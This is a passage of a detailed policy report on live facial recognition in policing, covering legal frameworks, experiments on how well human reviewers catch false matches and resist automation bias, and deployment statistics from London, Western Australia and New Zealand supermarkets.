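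The court rejected Bridges's argument that the deployments were disproportionate, agreeing with the lower court that their benefits outweighed their small effect on him. In August 2020, more than two and a half years after the first scan, it granted only a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully. The judgment sets conditions that police must meet before a deployment but contains no rule about when an operator should halt one.

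### The promised British statute

The government now proposes to put these conditions into legislation. The Home Office consulted on a new legal framework from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026 and received 13,845 responses, according to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*. In its reply of 4 November 2026, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (Home Office, 2026), the government said it intends to introduce a statutory framework and create an independent oversight body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

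According to the Home Office, the law will require police use to be proportionate and "intelligence led", meaning officers must believe wanted people could be present in the area. That test may be easy to pass in a busy city centre. The technology will also have to undergo rigorous independent testing for bias by age, gender and race, which would make the main lesson of *Bridges* on equality an explicit rule.

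The EU's Article 5 uses a closed list of purposes and a minimum sentence to limit searches. The British government would instead weigh the seriousness of the crime alongside the scale of the deployment and its effect on individual rights, Biometric Update reported. It also plans to use live facial recognition for general immigration enforcement. A flexible test can suit unusual cases that a fixed list would miss, but it leaves more to the judgement of the police, which was part of the problem in *Bridges*.

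It is less clear how the new body would stop a police force from using facial recognition. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* described a power to pause deployments. The Home Office describes a more limited power to take enforcement action in extreme cases, which might end in a court injunction against the force. If only a judge can order a halt, the body will have to prepare a case first, and it could hardly do that during an afternoon's deployment.

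Big Brother Watch objects that the promised codes of practice offer little legal accountability if police breach them, and wants the government to halt the expansion of facial recognition until the safeguards exist. The government is instead spending £11 million to triple the number of live facial recognition vans available to forces in England and Wales. The criticism of the codes may prove too strong, because the body could have real powers to enforce them, but nobody can judge that until a bill is available.

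On 17 November 2026, the government had yet to lay the Police Reform Bill before Parliament. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the proposals but still had questions. He asked which oversight mechanisms would be in the legislation and which in the code, how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the new body would have enough resources.

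Webster also asked how anyone would enforce the rules against businesses, which the government plans to cover in a separate code. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and data policy, wants that code to be mandatory, according to Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute wants UK to make retail facial recognition code mandatory*.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal statute on facial recognition. The Constitution requires probable cause for an arrest, but state and local rules on facial recognition searches differ widely. In 2019, San Francisco banned its city departments, including the police, from using the technology. Washington State's 2020 law generally requires a warrant for real-time identification, with exceptions for emergencies and for court-ordered searches for missing people. When a public agency uses facial recognition in decisions with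 legal effects, that law also requires review by trained people with the authority to change them.

Under a law Maryland passed in 2024, a facial recognition match cannot be the sole basis for probable cause. Illinois law generally requires companies to get a person's written consent before collecting a scan of their face, but it exempts government agencies. Some limits come from litigation. In Detroit, for example, the police accepted restrictions on arrests in a 2024 settlement.

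## Can a human reviewer tell when the software has matched the wrong person?

The AI Act's rule that two people must confirm an identification relies on a competent person being able to tell whether two photographs show the same face. People do this easily with friends and relatives, even in poor pictures, but it is much harder with strangers. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, put error rates at up to 20% even for high-quality photographs with uniform lighting and similar poses and expressions.

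Facial recognition reviewers have an even harder job, because they see only pairs of faces that the software has already rated as similar. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested 801 untrained volunteers on such pairs. The US Department of Homeland Security sponsored the research.

### False matches from four commercial algorithms

The researchers ran passport-style photographs of about 2,000 people, excluding twins, through four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy, making almost nine million comparisons in all. For each algorithm, they found the score thresholds at which it would wrongly match one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million pairs of different people. This proportion, called the false match rate, allows a fair comparison between algorithms whose scores are not directly comparable.

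The four thresholds mark off three bands. The researchers generally took each algorithm's three highest-scoring false matches from each band, so they tested people on the hardest pairs available. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs from one algorithm, made up of three false matches from each band and three true matches. The seven possible answers ranged from absolute certainty that the faces were of different people to absolute certainty that they were of the same person. "Not sure" counted as "different". The volunteers had no time limit and did not know what the algorithm had decided.

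| False match rate of the software | False matches accepted | False matches caught | Sensitivity, *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1.81 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | about 90% | 1.70 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 79% | 1.24 |

The volunteers also confirmed only 67% of the true matches. The software would have accepted all of them, because it had scored every true match higher than any false one.

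Edakoth and colleagues found that volunteers' detection of false matches fell from 91.5% to 79% at the strictest setting. The share of false matches that volunteers missed more than doubled, from 8.5% to 21%, but the paper's discussion mistakenly says that detection fell by more than half. The difference matters when deciding whether human review is worth having, because untrained people still caught about four in five of the hardest errors.

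### Why a stricter threshold leaves harder errors

Raising the threshold removes the false matches with the lowest similarity scores. The false matches that remain are between the most similar faces, and people tend to find those faces alike too.

Among nine million comparisons of different people, a false match rate of one in 1,000 produces about 9,000 false matches, and a rate of one in 100,000 produces about 90. If reviewers accept 8.5% of the first group and 21% of the second, about 760 errors get past them at the looser setting and 19 at the stricter one. The stricter setting therefore reduces the software's errors a hundredfold, but reduces the errors that remain after review only about fortyfold. This calculation is rough because it applies the results for the hardest pairs to all the others, so the exact numbers mean little. A stricter threshold is still clearly better for the people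 scanned, but a police force that adopted one would be mistaken to expect its reviewers to catch the same share of the remaining false matches.

Police may already work well beyond the strictest band. The Home Office's figure of one false alert per 6,000 people, with 10,000 images on the list, amounts to about one false match in 60 million comparisons. The test conditions differ too much for an exact comparison. But Edakoth and colleagues found too few false matches at rates below one in a million to include any, and they expect reviewers to do worse at those rates.

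The size of the database has a similar effect, because a search of millions of faces is more likely to turn up a near-double than a search of 2,000. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) noticed this in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, when they tested people on the results of searches through more than a million Australian passport photographs. Participants made many mistakes even when the right person was absent from the results, which the researchers attributed to how closely the wrong faces the software returned resembled the target.

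The choice of algorithm also matters. In the strictest band of the 2026 experiment, *d′* ranged from 1.06 for one algorithm's pairs to 1.44 for another's, although the two algorithms had comparable error rates. These figures imply that volunteers accepted about 29% of the first algorithm's false matches and 17% of the second's. An agency that relies on human review might therefore benefit from buying software whose mistakes are easier for people to recognize. But the evidence for choosing any particular algorithm is thin, because each contributed only three false matches to each band.

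### What the volunteers' sensitivity means for real alerts

For matches that people accept rather than dismiss, the formula for *d′* is:

*d′* = *z*(true positive rate) − *z*(false positive rate)

The true positive rate is the share of true matches that reviewers accept, and the false positive rate is the share of false matches that they accept. In the strictest band these are 0.67 and 0.21. On the normal curve, *z*(0.67) is 0.44 and *z*(0.21) is −0.81, so:

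*d′* = 0.44 − (−0.81) = 0.44 + 0.81 = 1.25

The paper reports 1.24, and rounding explains the difference. Counting dismissals instead of acceptances gives the same answer, because *z*(0.79) − *z*(0.33) is also 1.25.

If reviewers like these had handled the 292 alerts in the Western Australian trial, they would have dismissed about seven of the nine incorrect alerts, but also 93 of the 283 correct ones. No police force would tolerate losing that many correct alerts for long, and officers who knew that most alerts were right would presumably accept more of them. If they dismissed only 5% of the correct alerts, then with a *d′* of 1.24, they would catch about three of the nine incorrect ones.

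Edakoth and colleagues also report that volunteers applied a less cautious standard in the strictest band. This is probably because the faces looked more alike. A change of attitude is unlikely, since the pairs came in random order and nobody knew which band a pair belonged to.

### How far the results carry

The experiment had a much better sample of participants than of faces. Because some pairs appeared in more than one version of the test, the strictest band contained only nine different false matches, and the 67% figure is based on six true pairs. Another set of faces might give noticeably different percentages, though the decline from the loosest band to the strictest seems likely to hold.

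The conditions were also easier than in police work. The photographs were frontal, with neutral expressions, plain backgrounds and soft lighting, whereas a camera in a street or shop often captures a blurred face at an angle. The volunteers compared one pair at a time, while a detective may have to work through a whole candidate list. They also didn't have to decide while a person walked away from the camera. A field trial in London comes closer to that situation.

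The mix of pairs was also unrealistic. Three in four were false matches, compared with about one alert in 32 in Western Australia, and this may have encouraged volunteers to answer "different". White and colleagues cite laboratory research in which people checking photo identification missed a larger share of mismatches when these made up only 10% of cases. A reviewer who rarely sees an error may therefore miss more than 21% of the hard ones.

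Training could improve on these results, since the volunteers had none. Edakoth and colleagues think it likely that trained examiners would catch more.

### Two reviewers are better than one, but not twice as good

Article 14(5) would require both reviewers to confirm a match. If their errors were independent, they would both accept 0.21 × 0.21 = 4.4% of the false matches in the strictest band, compared with 21% for one reviewer. But they would both confirm only 0.67 × 0.67 = 45% of the true matches.

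An organisation could instead ask three people and follow the majority:

| Rule, assuming independent errors | False matches accepted | True matches confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 21% | 67% |
| Both of two reviewers | 4.4% | 45% |
| At least two of three reviewers | 11% | 75% |

A majority vote among three reviewers would do better than a single reviewer on both counts. But it would still let through more than twice as many false matches as requiring two reviewers to agree, and few police vans have three people free to review a match.

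All of these figures are too optimistic about false matches, because some faces are hard for everyone to tell apart. Suppose that half of the false matches are fairly easy and reviewers accept 2% of them, while the other half are close look-alikes and reviewers accept 40%. The average is still 21%. But two reviewers working independently will both accept 16% of the look-alikes and almost none of the easy pairs, which is 8% of all false matches and nearly double the 4.4% in the table.

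Reviewers may also share weaknesses. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (Dooley, Downing and colleagues, 2021) found that 545 non-experts were generally less accurate with dark-skinned and female faces, and more accurate when the face matched their own demographic group. Two officers from the same background may therefore make mistakes on the same faces. White and colleagues, however, found slightly higher accuracy for non-Caucasian faces, perhaps because the passport database was mostly Caucasian and so contained closer look-alikes for Caucasian faces.

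The first reviewer's answer can also sway the second. In an experiment in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, participants, including those who were good at recognising faces, leaned towards the earlier verdict of a fictional "super-recogniser", someone with an exceptional memory for faces.

### When the screen says "same person"

The 801 volunteers judged the faces without knowing the algorithm's decision, but a reviewer in a police van always knows it.

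Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured how knowing an earlier decision affected face matching by 376 volunteers. Some saw pairs of faces without labels, while others saw the same pairs labelled "same person" or "different people" and believed the label was the decision of a computer or another human. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of the volunteers who saw labels and "different people" for the other half.

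| Label beside the faces | True matches accepted | False matches accepted | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 |
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 |

The differences in *d′* were small enough to be due to chance. Howard and colleagues conclude that the labels changed how much resemblance people required before saying yes, rather than making them look less carefully, as earlier researchers had suspected. The contrast between the two labels was clear, but the rise from 19% with no label to 25% with "same person" is less certain because the margins of error overlap slightly.

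The labels swayed volunteers equally whether they were said to come from a person or a computer, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces than a computer's (18% against 8%). So an officer who claims to be sceptical of the technology may still follow it. The effect also seems to grow when the comparison is harder. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that the algorithm's answer influenced people more when masks hid part of the faces. A scarf or a blurred image might have the same effect.

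Time pressure adds to the difficulty. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds. The participants gave an answer, learned what a simulated system had decided, and then answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. Its advice raised their average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, with the largest gain at two seconds. They would have done better if they had always agreed with it.

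But the same advice made them worse at catching the software's mistakes. When the software was wrong, people who had been right often changed their minds. They switched to the wrong answer in 33% of these trials when their first answer had been a guess, compared with 6.7% when they had felt definite about it. Judged by average accuracy, this arrangement would have looked like a success, but a reviewer whose job is to stop false matches needs to do well when the software is wrong.

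Hua and colleagues could not show that people accepted more of the system's errors when they had less time. When the system was wrong, accuracy fell by 44% in the two-second condition, 45% in the five-second condition and 31% in the ten-second condition, but each condition contained only two errors. The faces had also disappeared before the advice arrived, so participants could not look again, as a live operator often can if the officers outside wait for her.

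### Experience is not the same as expertise

Many professionals make these mistakes. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), Australian passport officers compared people standing in front of them with photographs on identity cards. They accepted 14% of the fraudulent photographs, and in further tests they were no better at matching faces than students.

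In the 2015 experiment with passport photographs, participants had up to 18 seconds to decide whether the person in a new application appeared in a candidate list of eight faces chosen by the software, and if so, which face matched. Half of the lists contained the right person.

| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
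| Passport staff who review such lists at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The passport staff checked an average of 60 lists a day, and some had worked there for decades. Individual officers' accuracy ranged from about 20% to 85%, but White and colleagues found no link between accuracy and length of employment. A manager who assigned reviews by seniority would therefore be choosing more or less at random.

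The examiners, who compare faces in detail when colleagues suspect fraud, did much better. They missed the right person about as often as everyone else but were less likely to pick the wrong one, the error that can lead to a wrongful stop. The 18-second limit may have understated their skill, since the differences in earlier tests were largest when examiners had longer to look. But there were only seven examiners, and they still gave a wrong answer for nearly a third of the lists.

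It is unclear how they became so good. They had received more training than the other staff, but they also worked alongside specialists and may have stayed in the job because it suited them. Research gives only modest support for training as the explanation. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, describe its benefits as small and inconsistent. More specific methods seem to work better. Edakoth and colleagues cite an experiment in which novices improved after they were told to concentrate on particular facial features, and White and colleagues cite others in which people improved when told whether each answer was right.

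That kind of feedback is hard to get in live policing. Officers may find out within minutes that an operator wrongly confirmed an alert, but if she wrongly dismisses one, the person on the watchlist walks away and she never hears about it. A police force could provide this feedback by regularly testing operators on pairs of faces it already knows to be matches or non-matches.

The same tests could help it choose its reviewers, as White and colleagues recommend. There is some evidence that skilled reviewers can improve on the software's results. In two experiments, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, found that the average participant using a simulated system did worse than the system alone, but a relatively skilled subgroup did better. For now, many users have not been selected for their skill and have had little training.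 Stewart and Kukucka cite a report that only 5% of FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training in it.

### What a reviewer should not see

Hiding the verdict is the obvious remedy if seeing it distorts judgement. Stewart and Kukucka tested how two other kinds of information affect people who review candidate lists. Their 149 participants compared a picture of a suspect from a real criminal investigation with three candidates, none of whom was the suspect.

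In one task, the researchers randomly gave each candidate a confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. Participants rated the face with the highest score as the most similar, but they were no more likely to name that person as the culprit. In the other task, the researchers randomly assigned biographical details instead. One candidate supposedly had convictions for similar crimes, another had been in prison when the crime took place, and the third had served in the military. Of the participants who named somebody, 51% chose the candidate with the convictions, compared with 26% and 23% for the other two.

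In the first task, 74% of participants picked an innocent person, as did 57% in the second. Each task used only one set of faces, white men in the first and Black men in the second, so the results cannot establish whether biography biases people more than scores do. The participants were also untrained and mostly inattentive, and only 14% passed a check on what they had read. Their mistakes are still worrying because the innocent candidates did not look especially like the suspects, and a real search would return closer look-alikes.

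An operator needs to know why a person is on a watchlist to judge whether a stop is justified, but if she reads "robbery" before comparing the faces, it may affect what she sees. She could compare them first, record her answer and only then open the entry. Stewart and Kukucka recommend a similar sequence for candidate lists. They would hide the scores, shuffle the faces and have a second person check the result without knowing the first answer. They also suggest adding faces of people who cannot be guilty, to catch careless reviewers who choose one. Their experiment did not test any of these measures.

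*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested delayed advice in three experiments, with mixed results. The system giving the advice was right 92.5% of the time. In the first experiment, participants could choose whether to see its verdict, and they asked for it in about a quarter of trials. In the second, they always saw the verdict and could also ask for a similarity score. Neither arrangement improved overall accuracy.

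The third experiment, with 86 people, came closest to blind review. In one condition, participants first judged each pair without the system's verdict. They saw the verdict only if it contradicted theirs, and could then change their answer. They reached 93.2% accuracy, slightly above the system alone but not significantly better than when they saw its verdict from the start.

When the system was wrong, however, participants ended up agreeing with it about 38% of the time in the blind condition, compared with 28% when they saw its verdict from the start. In most of the blind-condition cases, the person had independently made the same mistake as the software, so no disagreement prompted a second look. In the rest, the person was right at first and then switched to the software's answer. Kokje and colleagues suggest that delayed advice may suit high-risk work such as passport control because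 it makes people more sceptical, but their figures only partly support this.

A police force could remove one of these two causes by making the first "no" final. In this experiment, that would have cut the share of system errors that got through from 38% to 26%. But people would also have rejected 10.6% of the system's correct answers instead of 4.3%, because they could no longer correct their own mistakes. These figures include both false matches and missed matches, so they are only a rough guide to what would happen with alerts. Even a perfectly blind review would miss the remaining 26%, because the person and the software made the same mistake on those pairs.

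## How can a live identification be stopped while it is happening?

When an operator makes the same mistake as the software, the next person who can correct it is an officer in the street, who can ask the misidentified person's name only after stopping them. The table shows who can halt a British live deployment at each step, and its times are rough estimates.

| Step | Who can stop it | What they have to go on | Time to act | What they can no longer undo |
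|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Superintendent or above | Written case for the place, purpose and watchlist | Days | Nothing yet |
| Watchlist | Staff who compile it | Photographs, warrants, court conditions | Hours to days | Nothing yet |
| Scanning | Commander, or an operator with authority | Signs of a fault, an unexpected crowd | Until the cameras go off | Scans already made |
| Alert and review | Operator | Two pictures and the reason for the listing | Seconds | The scan |
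| Decision on the street | Engagement officer | The alert and a view of the person | Seconds | The scan |
| Approach | The same officer | The person's answers | A minute or two | A stop in public |
| Identity check | The same officer or a supervisor | Documents, police records, perhaps fingerprints | Minutes | The time and the embarrassment |
| Release or arrest | The officer, then custody staff | All of the above | Hours, after an arrest | Loss of liberty |

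### Before the cameras start

The Met's current policy, from September 2024, allows live facial recognition in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing people, at protective security operations such as major events, and where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person will be in a particular place. The High Court of Justice's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), a summary of a ruling on that policy, adds that officers must assess proportionality before every deployment, including the risk of deterring people from protesting. They can refuse or change a deployment.

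The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 295 deployments between 6 January and 16 October. It gives a crime hotspot as the reason for 280 of them and an event for the other 15. None relied on specific intelligence about where a wanted person would be. The log covers only deployments that went ahead, so it cannot show how often authorising officers refused one.

One of the 15 events appears to be the first British use of live facial recognition at a protest. *England* (2026), an article by the civil liberties group Statewatch, reported that the Met took cameras to Camden in mid-May for a demonstration organised by the far-right activist Stephen Yaxley-Lennon. The log records 13,111 faces, three alerts and three arrests at King's Cross on Saturday 16 May. Those figures would not include anyone who stayed at home because of the cameras, so only the authorising officer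 could have taken such people into account.

An authorising officer can limit a deployment instead of refusing it. British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) requires the officer to consider whether ordinary police work could achieve the same aim, and whether a shorter deployment, a different place or fewer cameras would be enough. A superintendent could, for example, cut a deployment from six hours to two.

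Police forces currently compile their own watchlists for each deployment and typically discard them afterwards. According to LBC's *Top Met cop says national facial recognition 'watchlist' would be vital*, Ben Russell, the national police lead on facial recognition, wants a national watchlist of the most serious offenders. At a football match between teams from Manchester and London, for example, he says the police would want data on wanted people from both cities. This seems sensible, but staff running a deployment in London would then depend on another force to remove someone whose warrant a court had cancelled.

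### Who can switch off the cameras, and when?

British police operations usually have a gold commander, who sets the strategy, and a silver commander, who runs the operation on the day. British Transport Police policy requires the gold commander to be satisfied that operators and engagement officers are properly trained and briefed, and that the team guards against inappropriate responses to alerts. An operator who notices a problem would normally report it up this chain, unless the force has told her she may switch off the cameras herself.

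The College of Policing's guidance allows an inspector to authorise live facial recognition in an emergency, but a superintendent must be told as soon as practicable and can then end the deployment.

It is harder to say what should trigger a halt. The College's ceiling on false alerts, 0.1% of the people who pass the camera, would catch a serious malfunction, such as software loaded with the wrong threshold, but it is far too loose to stop a deployment that is merely going badly. An average Met deployment in 2026 scanned about 15,750 faces, so it would have needed about 16 false alerts to reach the ceiling. All 295 deployments together produced 17. The highest rate in the log, at Cricklewood Broadway in August, was one false alert among 3,500 faces, less than a third of the limit.

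A force could use a much lower number, pausing the cameras after a second false alert on the same day so that a supervisor could check the settings, the lighting and the two mistaken matches. At the Met's average error rate, chance alone would produce two false alerts in only about one deployment in 600. In 2026 the rule would have applied once, at Wood Green on 18 March, when two of 22 alerts were wrong. One pause in nine months would cause little disruption. However, the rule would depend on operators recording false alerts immediately, and it would not help the first person the system wrongly flagged.

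Some triggers, such as the anomalies in Western Australia's rules, don't require counting errors. In its policy, the British Transport Police warns that a busier scene can increase missed matches and false alerts and slow the processing of each face. The force's engineers record the system's calibration before a deployment, at regular intervals during it and after any change. The force also requires enough trained staff to be available to respond to alerts. A sudden crowd, a camera knocked out of position or the loss of half the engagement team would give a commander a reason to stop before anyone is misidentified.

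### From the alert to the identity check

People walk at about 1.4 metres a second. If officers are standing 30 metres beyond the point where the camera captures a face, the person will reach them about 21 seconds after an alert. The operator has to compare the pictures and send the officers an answer in that time.

A reviewer can prevent an approach only if the officers wait for her answer. The Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* describes a system that sends both images to officers on the ground, who decide whether the images match and whether to approach the person. The British Transport Police policy allows either the operator or an engagement officer to review an alert and make that decision. Under both arrangements, a person reviews the alert before a stop. Western Australia requires two people to agree, but neither description includes that requirement.

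The policy tells reviewers to consider the system's performance, the conditions and their own training and experience. In November 2026 the ICO reported that the Met does not refresh its training for live facial recognition or officially record who has completed it, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. The regulator still rated overall assurance for the force's live system as "reasonable". But without official records, a commander who must be satisfied that an operator has the right training would find it difficult to check.

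Once an officer has approached someone, the decision depends less on the face match than on what the police want from that person. The Met logged about 2,880 alerts from 4.6 million faces. Roughly 1,500 led to an arrest, and about 1,050 ended in "no action". Only 17 alerts were false, so around 1,000 correct matches ended without action. Some of these people may have been complying with court conditions, for instance, which an officer can only check by talking to them. About 50 more alerts were logged as true but unconfirmed, probably because officers never reached the person.

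These figures suggest that officers often decide to take no further action after an alert. They are weaker evidence of how officers treat a person who may have been misidentified, because false alerts are so rare. A team that worked one deployment a day would get a false alert about once every 17 days.

### How many false matches does review prevent?

The Home Office publishes a table that could answer this question. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026), which covers the Welsh ferry port of Holyhead, has one column for incorrect alerts and another for incorrect interventions. The difference between them is the number of false matches that went no further than the screen:

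share of false matches stopped = 1 − (incorrect interventions / incorrect alerts)

If there were ten incorrect alerts and three incorrect interventions, 70% of the incorrect alerts would not have led to an intervention. Reviewers would not have stopped all of these, since some people disappear into a crowd before officers reach them. The table also separates positive alerts from positive interventions, so a reader can see whether reviewers are rejecting correct matches too.

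In November 2025, however, the cameras at Holyhead scanned 7,512 faces and produced two alerts. Both were correct and led to interventions, one of which ended in an arrest or other disposal. Because there were no incorrect alerts, a reviewer had nothing to prevent, and the formula would divide zero by zero.

The Met's first trials produced many more errors. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six deployments in 2018 and 2019 and analysed 42 alerts for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). Operators rejected 16 alerts as not credible and accepted 26. Four of those 26 people were lost in the crowd, and officers stopped the other 22. The system had correctly identified 8 of the people stopped and misidentified 14.

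Fussey and Murray described a presumption in favour of intervening, which fits those numbers. If all 16 rejected alerts were false, operators caught 16 of the 30 known false matches. The software is now much more accurate, so the trials are a poor guide to how often current systems make mistakes, but they are still useful evidence of what operators do when many alerts are wrong.

| Deployments | Alerts | Incorrect alerts | Incorrect alerts that did not lead to a stop |
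|---|---|---|---|
| London trials, 2018–19 | 42 | 30, if every rejected alert was false | 16 |
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | 2,077 | 10 | 4 |
| Met, January to mid-October 2026 | about 2,880 | 17 | unclear |
| Western Australia, June to October 2026 | 292 | 9 | 0 |
| Holyhead, November 2025 | 2 | 0 | none to prevent |

The second row comes from the Metropolitan Police's 2025 annual report, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*, which credited that year's deployments with 962 arrests. The BBC reported that none of these arrests followed a false alert. Four of the ten false matches did not lead to a stop, but with so few cases, the underlying share could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

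Incorrect alerts fell from about 71% of all alerts in the trials to less than 1% in London today. Reviewers seem to have caught a smaller share of the incorrect alerts that remained, though the counts are too small to establish a trend. A decline like this would fit the experiments in which people found it harder to spot the false matches that survive a stricter threshold, as the Met used a fairly strict threshold of 0.64 throughout 2026.

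The 2026 row is unclear because of how the Met labels its errors. The log has columns for confirmed and unconfirmed false alerts, and it lists all 17 as confirmed. The College of Policing uses "false alert" for a match that the operator rejects without any engagement, and "confirmed false alert" for one that officers find to be wrong after engaging the person. If the Met follows those definitions, officers approached all 17 people and review prevented none of the stops. But the Met may only mean that it has confirmed the error. The log also contains mistakes, such as a September row for Catford that gives a total of 13 alerts but counts 13 true alerts and one false one.

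The next annual report may clear this up. The Metropolitan Police told Statewatch that the report would be published around October 2026, but on 19 November the 2025 edition was still the latest on its website.

### How officers could have ended Shaun Thompson's stop

On 23 February 2024, Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, walked past a facial recognition deployment near London Bridge. The system matched him to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Brothers can look so alike that a careful operator with plenty of time might have confirmed the match too.

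The officers who stopped Thompson were in a better position than the operator because they could ask him questions. They asked him to prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints, according to the High Court of Justice. Thompson has said they held him for more than 20 minutes and let him go after he showed them a copy of his passport.

The officers had several chances to end the stop sooner. The man's name alone might not have satisfied them, because a wanted man could give a false one. But they could have asked whether he had a brother, compared his details with those of the man on the list, and looked for differences between his face and the photograph. Any of these checks could have raised enough doubt to let him go.

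The threat of arrest is the hardest part to defend. An innocent person may refuse to give fingerprints for the same reasons as a guilty one, so Thompson's refusal added nothing to the evidence that he was the wanted man, though it gave the officers a reason to treat him as uncooperative. In effect, the match left him to prove that he was someone else. A force could make this less likely by requiring officers to consult a supervisor who is not at the scene before they threaten to arrest anyone whose only link to the watchlist is the match.

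Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy in the High Court, arguing that it left officers too much discretion over where, why and against whom they used live facial recognition. The court dismissed their claim on 21 April 2026. It found that the policy's limits on purposes, watchlists and locations, together with senior authorisation, prevented arbitrary decisions. It distinguished the policy from the one in *Bridges*, which had lacked clear criteria on watchlists and locations.

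The court judged the policy of September 2024, which the Met adopted more than six months after the stop. The claimants did not challenge the policy's proportionality or bring a claim under the equality duty. The ruling therefore gives the Met considerable support on the early steps of authorisation and the watchlist, but the court did not decide whether the officers should have let Thompson go sooner. Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, reported that an appeal was planned.

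### When the operator is somewhere else

The Met usually uses a van that carries the cameras and computers. In a pilot in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026, the force attached cameras to lampposts instead. Staff switched them on and monitored them remotely, while officers waited in the street to make stops.

During the Metropolitan Police's six-month pilot, over 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026) implies that the cameras ran for about 100 hours, so they scanned nearly 80 faces a minute. The force reported only one false alert. Its log for the last three months of the pilot supports this, listing a single false alert in Croydon, on 9 January. The force has not published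 the full evaluation.

An operator who monitors remotely, rather than from a van at the scene, has to stop an intervention by radio or phone message, and she may not see whether officers have already reached the person. If the connection fails, her refusal can arrive too late. A sensible rule would be that officers do not approach until they have received her confirmation, so that a lost connection prevents the intervention.

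An operator in a quiet room can have a larger screen and fewer distractions, and a second reviewer could serve several sites, which would make a two-person check cheaper. But a force could also use this arrangement to have one operator watch several sites alone. If two alerts arrived together, she would have to leave one waiting while the person it flagged walked towards the officers.

The Met plans to use fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, has indicated that some will be on the newly pedestrianised Oxford Street, Liang reports. The crowds there are larger. On 23 July a deployment at Oxford Circus scanned 50,465 faces in just over six hours, about 136 a minute, and produced 12 alerts. One operator could manage that many alerts, but officers would have more difficulty finding the right person in that crowd, and a mistaken description over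 the radio could lead them to stop someone the system had never flagged.

Passers-by can sometimes avoid being scanned by taking another route. British Transport Police says it offers one to people who would rather not enter the area its cameras cover. This is practical on a station concourse with two entrances, but on a shopping street people may have to stay away from the shops, especially if the cameras stay up all year and people cannot tell when they are on.

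### Supermarkets in New Zealand

Staff usually have more time to check a match in a shop than on a street, because customers tend to stay for several minutes. Staff can look at both pictures, ask a colleague and check again at the next aisle before they decide.

Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand grocery company, tested live facial recognition in 25 supermarkets in 2024. The watchlists contained people whom a store had linked to serious harmful behaviour, such as violence. After an alert, two trained staff members had to agree on the match before anyone acted. New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner published the findings of his inquiry into the trial in June 2025.

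The cameras made almost 226 million scans, counting repeat visits, and produced 1,742 alerts. In the two-person check, staff confirmed 1,208 of these (about 69%) and set aside nearly a third, a much larger share than the 3% that police in Western Australia counted as incorrect. The 534 unconfirmed alerts were not necessarily all false, because staff may have rejected some correct matches or been unable to decide. But the figure does suggest that two people with a few minutes to check will sometimes reject the system's match.

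The check did not always work. In April 2024, staff at a supermarket in Rotorua confronted Te Ani Solomon, a Māori woman, after wrongly identifying her as someone the store had banned. She said they told her to leave even though she had offered identification. The company blamed human error. Her passport or driving licence was better evidence than a resemblance between two pictures, but the staff, like the people who stopped Thompson, assumed the match was correct and expected her to disprove it.

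The company raised the similarity threshold from 90% to 92.5% during the trial. The Commissioner concluded that the trial complied with New Zealand's Privacy Act, partly because the system deleted almost all images within a minute, stores did not share their watchlists, and the company kept children and vulnerable people off them. He still wanted improvements before any permanent or wider use.

It is uncertain how far this would apply to other shops. The company knew that a regulator was watching, and it could assign two trained people to each alert. A small shop with one guard could not follow the same procedure. Its incentives may also discourage careful checking. Fraser Sampson, a former British biometrics commissioner who is now a director of the retail facial recognition company Facewatch, told Liberty Investigates that success for retailers means keeping offenders out, while for the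 police it means making arrests. By that measure, a guard who wrongly turns someone away has still kept a suspected offender out, and he may never learn of his mistake, whereas police who arrest the wrong person will usually find out at the station.

### One officer with a phone

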